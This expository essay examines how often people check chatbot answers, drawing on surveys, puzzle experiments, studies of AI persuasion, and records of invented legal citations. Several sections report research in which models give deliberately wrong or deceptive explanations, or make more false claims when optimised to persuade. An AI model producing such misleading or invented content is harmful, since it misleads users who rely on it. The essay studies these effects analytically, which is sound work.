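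Finding out whether distrust makes people careful requires asking the same people about their attitudes and their behaviour. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants said how much they trusted each online source they had used for health information in the past year, whether they had cross-checked its information and whether they had followed it.

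| Source | People who used it | Cross-checked the information | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49% | 63% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31% | 65% |
| Social media | 119 | 36% | 50% |
| Health forums | 84 | 23% | 58% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19% | 48% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11% | 58% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 13% | 42% |

Of the 63 people who had used chatbots, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed it. Both shares were lower than those for search engines, health websites, social media and forums, although people cross-checked health apps and voice assistants even less.

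Because the group had only 63 people, the share of similar users who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%, and the share who follow the advice from 36% to 60%. The difference in checking between chatbots and search engines is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between chatbots and forums could easily be.

Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots than with other sources. The lower rate of following advice fits that description, but the lower rate of checking it does not, at least on its own. Since 30 people followed a chatbot's advice and only 12 checked any, at least 18 followed it without ever checking. At least 21 did neither. Those 21 may have been cautious by not acting on the answers they read, which would have left them little reason to check. Together, the two figures suggest that some people ignored chatbots' advice and others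 followed it without checking, while fairly few checked it.

A difference in how often people used each tool could also be enough to make both figures lower for chatbots. The questions covered a whole year, and people probably used search engines far more often. Someone who looks up symptoms every week has many more chances to check an answer or follow one than someone who asked ChatGPT twice.

Participants reported treating the sources quite differently, but stated trust doesn't explain these differences because it hardly varied. The typical trustworthiness rating was 4 out of 5 for every source, from search engines to voice assistants.

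Yun and Bickmore also measured each participant's general attitude to AI and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are zero when two things are unrelated. People with a more positive attitude were more likely to use chatbots for health (0.36). They were also slightly less likely to cross-check health information (−0.13) and slightly more likely to follow it (0.13). The last two correlations cover all of a person's online sources, not just chatbots, which may make them weaker. On these figures, attitude to AI predicts chatbot use fairly well but barely predicts how carefully people treat what they read.

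### After people notice a misleading answer

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK or the US who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and noticed it giving deceptive answers. Afterwards, 54.1% kept using it as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

This is weaker evidence that people put up with being misled than it first appears, because "deceptive" was a broad category. The most common complaint, from 54% of respondents, was that answers were too simple, and it is hardly reckless to carry on after an oversimplified answer. Fewer reported outdated information (47%), factual errors (40%) or made-up stories (16%).

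Zhan and colleagues left out anyone who had given up on ChatGPT more than six months earlier, so the true share who stop using it is probably higher than 7.3%. They also left out people who had never noticed a misleading answer, though some of these people had presumably believed several. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, after the survey, so all of these experiences involved models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

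What people did afterwards was most strongly related to how worthwhile they found ChatGPT. That is partly circular, since people who find a tool worthwhile tend to keep using it. Only 8.6% of respondents, or 19 people, said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, and they tended to cut back on using it. Those who sometimes checked tended to carry on. Perhaps people who check everything find more mistakes, or perhaps they find that checking everything defeats the purpose of asking.

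In the interviews, people who cut back on using ChatGPT did not always trust it less. Eight of the 12 had stopped using it, or used it less, for the kind of task where it had misled them. Four of the eight said their trust had fallen, two said it had stayed about the same, and two said it had risen since they began using ChatGPT because they had come to see its advantages. A survey that measured only trust would have missed half of the people who became more careful.

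The four whose trust had not fallen seem to have learned what ChatGPT was bad at without lowering their overall opinion of it. One person whose trust had fallen still used ChatGPT but tried to "steer clear of using it for tasks where it's not doing great". This is closer to discernment than to discounting, but it only distinguishes between tasks. Someone who stops using ChatGPT for one task may still believe every answer it gives on the others.

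Most interviewees said they decided whether to check an answer based on how much depended on it. Only one, a solicitor, reported checking nearly every answer in detail. But the solicitor also admitted to feeling "incompetent" when ChatGPT answered on an unfamiliar subject, and said of such answers, "I would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth". Even the most careful person in the group seems to have checked answers only when checking was easy.

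This is a reason to doubt what people say about their own checking. The solicitor was probably sincere, but people also forget what they did or give the answer that makes them look responsible. The Reuters Institute gives the same warning about its question on how often people click through from a chatbot to the original news source. In the countries where it asked this, about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through. Taken literally, that is nearly half of those users. People probably check less often than they say, and observing them as they use chatbots gives a better measure.

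### Two readings of high use and low trust

On a hopeful reading, people can use AI often and safely without trusting it, because their distrust makes them careful. They ask a chatbot to reword an email or suggest names for a cat, where a bad answer does no harm, and they check the answer or go elsewhere when more is at stake. The interviews by Zhan and colleagues mostly fit this reading. So does the Reuters Institute's finding that chatbot users who click through to a news source are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the story.

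On the other reading, people tell pollsters they distrust AI but then behave much like everyone else. Two-thirds of people told Gillespie and colleagues that they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they were making mistakes in their work because of AI, according to The New Times. Both figures appear to concern AI at work, where mistakes can have serious consequences. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, most students followed the advice of a chatbot they considered unreliable.

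Neither workplace figure is conclusive. Using an answer without evaluating it can be sensible if little depends on it. The 56% could even be a hopeful sign, since people can only report mistakes they have found. For the same reason, the number of mistakes they have not found is unknown.

Low trust can also be poor judgement, depending on how accurate the chatbot is, which opinion surveys don't measure. When journalists audited chatbots' answers about the news in 2025, they found major problems of accuracy in 20% of them. A user who expected that rate would be perfectly calibrated, but she could reasonably answer yes or no if asked whether she trusted news from chatbots, since most answers are sound but one in five is not. A better survey would ask people how many answers out of 100 they expect to be wrong on each subject, and compare their estimates with the chatbot's record.

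The evidence partly supports both readings. Distrust seems to affect whether people use a chatbot, and for which tasks, more than what they do with its answers. Attitudes to AI were more closely related to whether people used chatbots for health than to whether they checked the answers, and the interviewees who had been misled mostly responded by moving a task elsewhere.

Distrust of this kind reduces the number of false beliefs by reducing how many claims people read, but it may leave their chance of accepting a false one nearly unchanged. If people concerned about AI accepted false health claims as readily as people excited about it, and each user read the same number of claims, the concerned group would end up with about a third as many false beliefs per person, because only 21% of them use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of the excited group. But the 21% who do use them would be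 no safer than the excited users, and the concerned group as a whole would miss true answers in the same proportion as false ones.

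## Why people use answers they have not checked

Checking an answer takes time, and people use chatbots largely to save time. Someone who expects one answer in ten to be wrong may still decide that finding the wrong ones isn't worth the effort. This could explain why people who distrust AI seem to check it hardly more often than people who like it.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when:

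cost of the check < chance of an error × loss from the error × chance that the check finds it

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a user $20, and a check costs her $1 of her time and finds 80% of errors. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a check saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $20 = $1.60 on average, so she checks. She misses a fifth of the errors, so she accepts a false answer 2% of the time. If a new version is right 95% of the time, a check saves her only $0.80, less than the check costs, so she stops checking and accepts a false answer 5% of the time.

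| Chatbot's reliability | Average saving from a check | Does she check? | False answers accepted | Her expected cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.60 | Yes | 2% | $1.40 |
| 95% | $0.80 | No | 5% | $1.00 |
| 98% | $0.32 | No | 2% | $0.40 |
| 99% | $0.16 | No | 1% | $0.20 |

Suppose a user can pay $1 to check a chatbot's answer, the check catches 80% of false answers, and each false answer she accepts costs her $20. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, she checks, accepts a false answer 2% of the time, and pays an average of $1.40 per question. If it is right 95% of the time, checking would cost her an average of $1.20 and not checking costs $1, so she is right to stop. The better chatbot saves her money but misleads her more than twice as often, because she now accepts a false answer 5% of the time. She stops checking when accuracy reaches 93.75%, and it has to reach 98%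 before she accepts as few false answers as she did at 90%.

The jump is this abrupt only because every error harms her equally. If some errors did more harm than others, she would first stop checking the answers that matter least, and the share of false answers she accepts would change gradually.

The example also assumes that she knows how reliable the chatbot is. If she thinks the 90% version is right 98% of the time, she will expect a check to save her only 32 cents, so she won't check. And the example assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to find than the old ones. If a check found only 40% of errors, it would save only 80 cents even at 90% reliability, and she would never have started checking.

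Finally, she bears the whole loss herself. If someone else bore half of it, she would count only her own $10, and at 90% reliability she would skip the check. Together they would then lose $2 per answer instead of $1.40.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discussed a similar problem, "automation complacency", in which people monitor an automated system poorly, particularly when other tasks compete for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. The formula describes a deliberate choice about whether to check, but a complacent person may never make one. The difference is greatest when the stakes rise, because someone who weighs the effort of checking against the risk of error will start checking again and a complacent person may not.

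### Puzzles that take seconds to check

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which takes a few seconds to check.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles of this kind. Most participants could ask a chatbot for help. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation each time.

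In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although it was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

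The figure of 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that already tempt people, so some participants who "followed" it would have written 10 cents without its help. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles that participants answered without consulting the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

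The formula predicts that people will check more when errors have worse consequences. In another experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each puzzle they solved, and told them after each one whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other half. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more skeptical of every answer.

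People who could earn money by spotting a wrong answer accepted fewer wrong answers, but they still accepted 58% of them. They were probably thinking harder in general, because 64% of them solved a puzzle without the chatbot, compared with 42% of the unpaid group. The chatbot still swayed them almost as much, since they solved 36 percentage points more puzzles when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 38 points more for the unpaid group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, which made a large difference on its own in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

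Making answers harder to check had less effect than one would expect from the formula. People followed 72% of wrong answers when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, compared with 75% when they had no limit. Perhaps few of them were checking even without a limit.

People who trusted AI more were easier to mislead. In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. The surveys found a much weaker link between trust and care. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, and some may have reported trusting the chatbot partly because they had just relied on it seven times.

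### Clicks and questions in ordinary use

People may check answers to their own questions more carefully than answers to a researcher's puzzles. Google answers many searches with an AI summary that links to its sources, so a reader can start checking it with one click. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults, of whom 58% made at least one search in March 2025 that produced a summary. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't.

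People also click because they want to read more, so not every click is a check. Readers can also compare a summary with the snippets below it without clicking. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a short answer settles, which would explain part of the gap between 8% and 15%. Still, even if every click on any link were a check, people would have checked at most about 9% of the summaries by clicking, much less than the checking chatbot users reported to the Reuters Institute.

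A rate this low may be sensible. If 5% of summaries are wrong and opening the source reveals 80% of the errors, a reader finds on average one error for every 25 sources she opens. At 30 seconds per source, that is about 12 minutes of reading for each error found, so checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse than losing that much time. Most searches are probably not that important. To judge whether people check when it matters, we would need to know whether they clicked more often when looking up a drug dose than when looking up an actor's age, and the browsing records don't show this.

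For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its own models to search 9,830 conversations with Claude, from one week in January 2026, for signs of careful use. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something finished, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in those conversations gave better instructions than other users, and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice that something was missing.

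People may not check an answer because it looks finished. Anthropic also offers two innocent explanations. Facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page, and users may test the result outside the conversation, where Anthropic can't see them. The second explanation is quite plausible for code, because people normally check a program by running it.

### Handing over whole tasks

An AI agent carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and reports back when it finishes. Longer tasks give it more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time will get all 50 right only about 60% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes (as good agents often do). Longer tasks are also more work to check, and a user who wasn't involved in the steps will find it harder to see where the agent went wrong.

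Suppose a programmer gives an agent a day's work, and the agent has a 20% chance of making a serious error that would take her five hours to fix. A careful review would find 60% of such errors, which would save her 36 minutes on average (0.2 × 0.6 × 5 hours). The review would take two hours, so it isn't worth doing. A ten-minute test that finds 40% of the errors saves 24 minutes on average, so she runs the test and skips the review. As a result, she accepts work with a serious error 12% of the time.

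If the error will harm her customers more than her, 12% is too high, but she may have no reason to lower it. She may also overestimate how much her test finds, as the evaluators did with the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained. Reading the agent's own summary of its work is not a check, because the same system wrote it.

The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, applies Shaw and Nave's term to this kind of work. An engineer who delegates a task but still takes responsibility for the answer is offloading work, and has surrendered only on feeling that there is nothing left to check. Osmani thinks most engineers surrender without noticing, though this is one engineer's impression rather than a measurement. Anthropic reports only that a preliminary analysis of Claude Code, its programming agent, found patterns consistent with those in ordinary conversations.

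### Invented cases in court

Users are probably most likely to learn to check AI answers when they use them in court, because anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, opponents have a strong incentive to catch a fake one, and judges publicly punish people who cite one.

In 2023, two lawyers for a client suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The story spread around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, he called that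 hope naive (Willison, 2025).

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has been collecting decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. His database held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports that offenders had most often used chatbots. Specialised legal research tools also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33%, in a 2025 article cited in *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026).

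For a lawyer, checking a chatbot's citations is usually worth the time. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 invented or garbled 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a filing with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one bad one, or somewhat less if bad citations tend to occur together. Suppose looking up all ten takes $50 of a lawyer's time, at ten minutes in total, and only one bad filing in ten leads to a $5,000 fine. The $50 lookup still avoids about $245 in fines on average. Lawyers who skipped it were therefore probably not weighing the costs sensibly. They either badly underestimated how often the chatbot invents cases or never thought about it.

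Some lawyers have kept filing fake citations after a warning. In the New York appeal LeTennier, a lawyer filed 23 of them, many after being alerted to the problem. The lawyer told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, and the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones. In a libel suit against Mike Lindell, the founder of My Pillow, the judge wrote that earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact", as quoted in Reason's *AI in Court*. An Indiana court had already concluded in February 2025 that lesser sanctions were not deterring people. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses on AI.

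These cases are good evidence that publicity and fines don't stop everyone, but poor evidence about the typical user, because the database records only failures. A lawyer who read about the Avianca case and has looked up every citation since won't appear in it. Many of the people it does record had little chance to learn from their own mistakes. Someone who represents themselves at an employment tribunal once in a lifetime can learn only from other people's mistakes. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) put 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in a category made up mostly of people representing themselves, and 18% in one for lawyers and law firms.

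Experience doesn't always help either. In November 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England turned out to have cited a non-existent case in the High Court. According to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

### Is the rate falling?

Recorded cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Some of that fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the figures go by the date of each decision, the database now contains about 1,630 decisions from before mid-May, but it held only 1,455 at the time, so roughly one in ten was missing. A similar backlog now would account for much of the decline.

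If the decline is real, it may have little to do with users. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in free versions of ChatGPT up to GPT-5.1, which did significantly worse than earlier models. OpenAI has released several models since then. Lee, who knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025, expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, and admits that was wrong.

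Nobody knows the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing, which is needed to tell whether people are learning. Charlotin's database leaves out every fake that no judge noticed or mentioned, and the number of AI-assisted filings is even harder to establish. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that a Stanford study published in November 2026 was the first to try to measure AI use in state trial courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County in 2026. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers used filings from Charlotin's database to calibrate their detectors and reach a cautious estimate.

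A rough calculation suggests that courts publicly identify invented material in well under 1% of AI-assisted filings. Liu and colleagues mention 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025. If a third of those contained one AI-assisted filing each, there would be about 210,000 such filings. Charlotin's worldwide count for 2026 was 1,390, or 0.7% of that number. Including state courts, which handle nearly all US cases, would lower the percentage further. The share of filings that contain invented material could be many times higher than the share courts identify.

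The share of AI-assisted filings that contain fake citations is probably well below half. GPT-5.1's error rate would put a fake in roughly half of filings with ten unchecked citations, and at that rate judges and opposing lawyers would be finding fakes constantly. Many people must be checking, using better tools or citing few cases. (The Stanford team examined complaints, which usually cite fewer cases than briefs.) AI use has grown so fast that the recorded rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen in 2026, even if the backlog explains the whole decline in the count of recorded cases.

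*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) lists a proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would make the count of sanctions more accurate, but it would still miss filings with AI errors that nobody caught.

Scientific papers can give a fuller picture, because researchers can audit the references without waiting for someone to complain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. That is about 0.13% of all the references, but the share for 2025 alone must be higher because the papers span many years. Moderators of preprints and journals caught only a fraction of the fakes. Scientists can look up a reference as easily as lawyers can look up a case, and should know the literature better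 than most litigants know the law. They are less likely to face a fine or a hostile opponent, but Yin's figures can't show whether that makes them more careless than lawyers.

### When not checking is reasonable

People who check only the answers where an error would cost a lot can avoid most of the harm, even though they still accept most of the false answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions, and it is right 95% of the time. An error would cost her $5 on 90 of the questions and $200 on the other ten. As before, a check costs $1 and finds 80% of errors.

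| What she checks | Cost of checking | Loss from errors | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $122.50 | 5 |
| The ten important answers | $10 | $42.50 | 4.6 |
| Everything | $100 | $24.50 | 1 |

Checking only the ten important answers costs her $52.50, less than half as much as either alternative, though a study that counted her false beliefs would find almost no benefit. Most of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed said they decided what to check by importance, and the paid participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment shifted toward doing so. But the user has to recognise the important questions, and even that is not always enough. The lawyers in Charlotin's database surely knew that a court filing was important, and Wu knew that the advice concerned his whole sesame crop.

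Cheaper checks would help with the rest. If a check cost 10 cents instead of a dollar, the user in the first example would keep checking until the chatbot was more than 99% reliable, and at 95% she would accept false answers 1% of the time instead of 5%. AI can lower the cost by doing some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them, working as an agent with access to legal databases and the web. It found 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without searching.

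| Planted error | What a person needs to find it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with official page numbers | 18.2% |

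GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones. These figures also don't include false alarms, and a tool that flagged many good citations would take up more of its user's time than it appears to. Still, the kind of fake citation that cost the Avianca lawyers $5,000 is now very cheap to catch. Hicks describes a free lookup service from the Free Law Project and a connector that lets an AI assistant search real cases while it writes.

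Quick checks work best on the errors that are already becoming rarer. Hicks cites a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A lawyer has to know the client and the case to find a needless concession. As models improve, checking becomes less worthwhile because errors are less frequent, and the remaining ones take longer to find and more often escape a check.

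People also have good reason to defer to a system that is better than they are. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants solved 46% of the puzzles alone and averaged 51% with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, it would raise their scores as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. A good chatbot in late 2026 would do far better than that on such puzzles.

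*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tests whether people rely on AI more than this argument can justify. Participants had an incentive to be accurate and could consult a model that answered almost every question wrongly. Access to its advice still made them less willing to say "I don't know". The paper argues that this can't be sensible delegation, since the model was unreliable. Relying on it was a mistake in hindsight, but participants who didn't know how bad the model was may have been applying a rule that works well with most chatbots. The result may therefore reflect poor calibration more than a refusal to think.

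Deferring to a better system also makes its errors harder to catch. Suppose a user is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions, a chatbot is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 86% of the time, so she should usually accept its answer. Her own opinion then does little to help her find the chatbot's mistakes, and she needs an outside source to catch most of them. If she doesn't have one, she may judge the answer by how it sounds.

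## How fluent, confident and friendly answers affect belief

A person's fluent, detailed explanation is some evidence that they know the subject, because most people soon run out of things to say about subjects they don't understand. But a language model writes as smoothly about a court case that doesn't exist as about one that does. According to *Can AI persuade us?* by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, people still tend to read fluency, coherence and detail as signs of expertise in AI-written text.

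A polished style may be only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones are polished. By Bayes' rule, a polished answer then has a 90.5% chance of being right, so the polish should hardly change how much a reader believes it.

### Length and the number of claims

A longer answer could be more convincing because it looks like more work, or because each extra point gives the reader another reason to agree. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers and asked how likely each one was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a few words on how sure the model was. People were most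 confident in the answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none.

The long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, participants would rate the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so these probabilities contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

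People also overestimated how often the models were right. That finding is weaker, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The effect of length doesn't have this problem, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

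In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a whole conversation persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved people 9.4 points toward the assigned position. Hackenburg and colleagues then had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

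| What they changed | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Used the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Told the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Sent whichever of several draft replies a reward model rated most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
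| Used ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Up, if later training was the same |
| Trained the model on conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Told the model to use invented information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out their personal experience, as human campaigners do, persuaded people less than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

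The methods that made the model more persuasive mostly also led it to make more claims that someone could check. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This doesn't prove that making more claims caused the increase, since a model told to argue from evidence also changes its tone and choice of arguments. Across the eight styles of argument that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

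False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. Telling a model to make things up did not increase its persuasiveness, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit better with the idea that models make false claims because they have to produce many supporting facts and run short of true ones.

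The number of false claims produced as a by-product can be large, though. The average condition had 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. The conditions designed for maximum persuasion had 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims. The persuasive effect rose by 69%, to 15.9 points, while the number of false claims each person read rose about sevenfold.

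### Stated confidence

People reasonably assume that a speaker who sounds certain has grounds for it, since someone who is often certain and wrong loses credibility. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin each explanation with a statement that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. This wording strongly affected how confident people were that the answer was right, whichever model had written it.

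Confident wording could help users if it matched the model's internal probability that its answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy.

The participants' own answers did not improve, however. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong helps people who can look it up or put off the decision, but these participants could do neither.

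Models may persuade better than people partly because they sound more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to talk quiz takers into right or wrong answers, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same job. The quiz takers, who earned money for being right, chose the persuader's answer 68% of the time when it was Claude and 60% when it was a person. Claude's messages expressed more conviction, but they presumably differed from the human ones in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the conviction mattered.

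### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the reader a reason to believe a claim, and even a bad reason can be convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the imagined example of a chatbot defending the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The chatbot says that lyophilisation and chromatography release greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers do use both processes, so a reader who looks them up will find that they are real.

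In an experiment at MIT, 589 Americans rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and others saw a verdict with an explanation written by GPT-3. The feedback was sometimes wrong. For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect, and many participants seem to have deferred to the system without needing a reason.

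Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This could mean that falsehoods are more persuasive, perhaps because they are more surprising. But people who already lean toward the truth have less room to change their ratings when an honest system agrees with them than when a deceptive one contradicts them, which could also explain the result. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

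People found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion, which gave them some protection against deception. But people who did well on puzzles that test reflection, such as the bat-and-ball problem, were not clearly harder to deceive. Spotting a bad argument may depend more on the argument than on how reflective the reader usually is, or seeing an AI's verdict may have discouraged people from reflecting at all.

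A source is more useful than an explanation because the reader can compare it with the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources raised people's confidence in a model's right answers more than in its wrong ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected the model's answer because it conflicted with the sources. Length and confident wording raise belief in true and false answers alike, but the sources in this study helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when they read them.

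### Warmth and flattery

People often assume that machines lack intuition and the human touch, which makes them wary of their advice. A conversational manner seems to weaken that assumption. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar that McVerry describes, 477 people tested what they thought was a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. The replies varied in how conversational they were, and people found the more conversational ones more credible, even for claims such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

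All the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether the conversational style would have raised belief in true ones as much. It probably would have, since nothing about a friendly tone favours false statements. Participants also only rated credibility after a single exchange, whereas a cancer patient would presumably want more than one exchange before deciding whether to refuse chemotherapy.

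*The Decision to Verify* tested people in conditions closer to normal use. It gave 199 people six obscure questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, whatever the answer looked like. Those who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not, perhaps because web pages on obscure subjects are hard to find or contradict each other.

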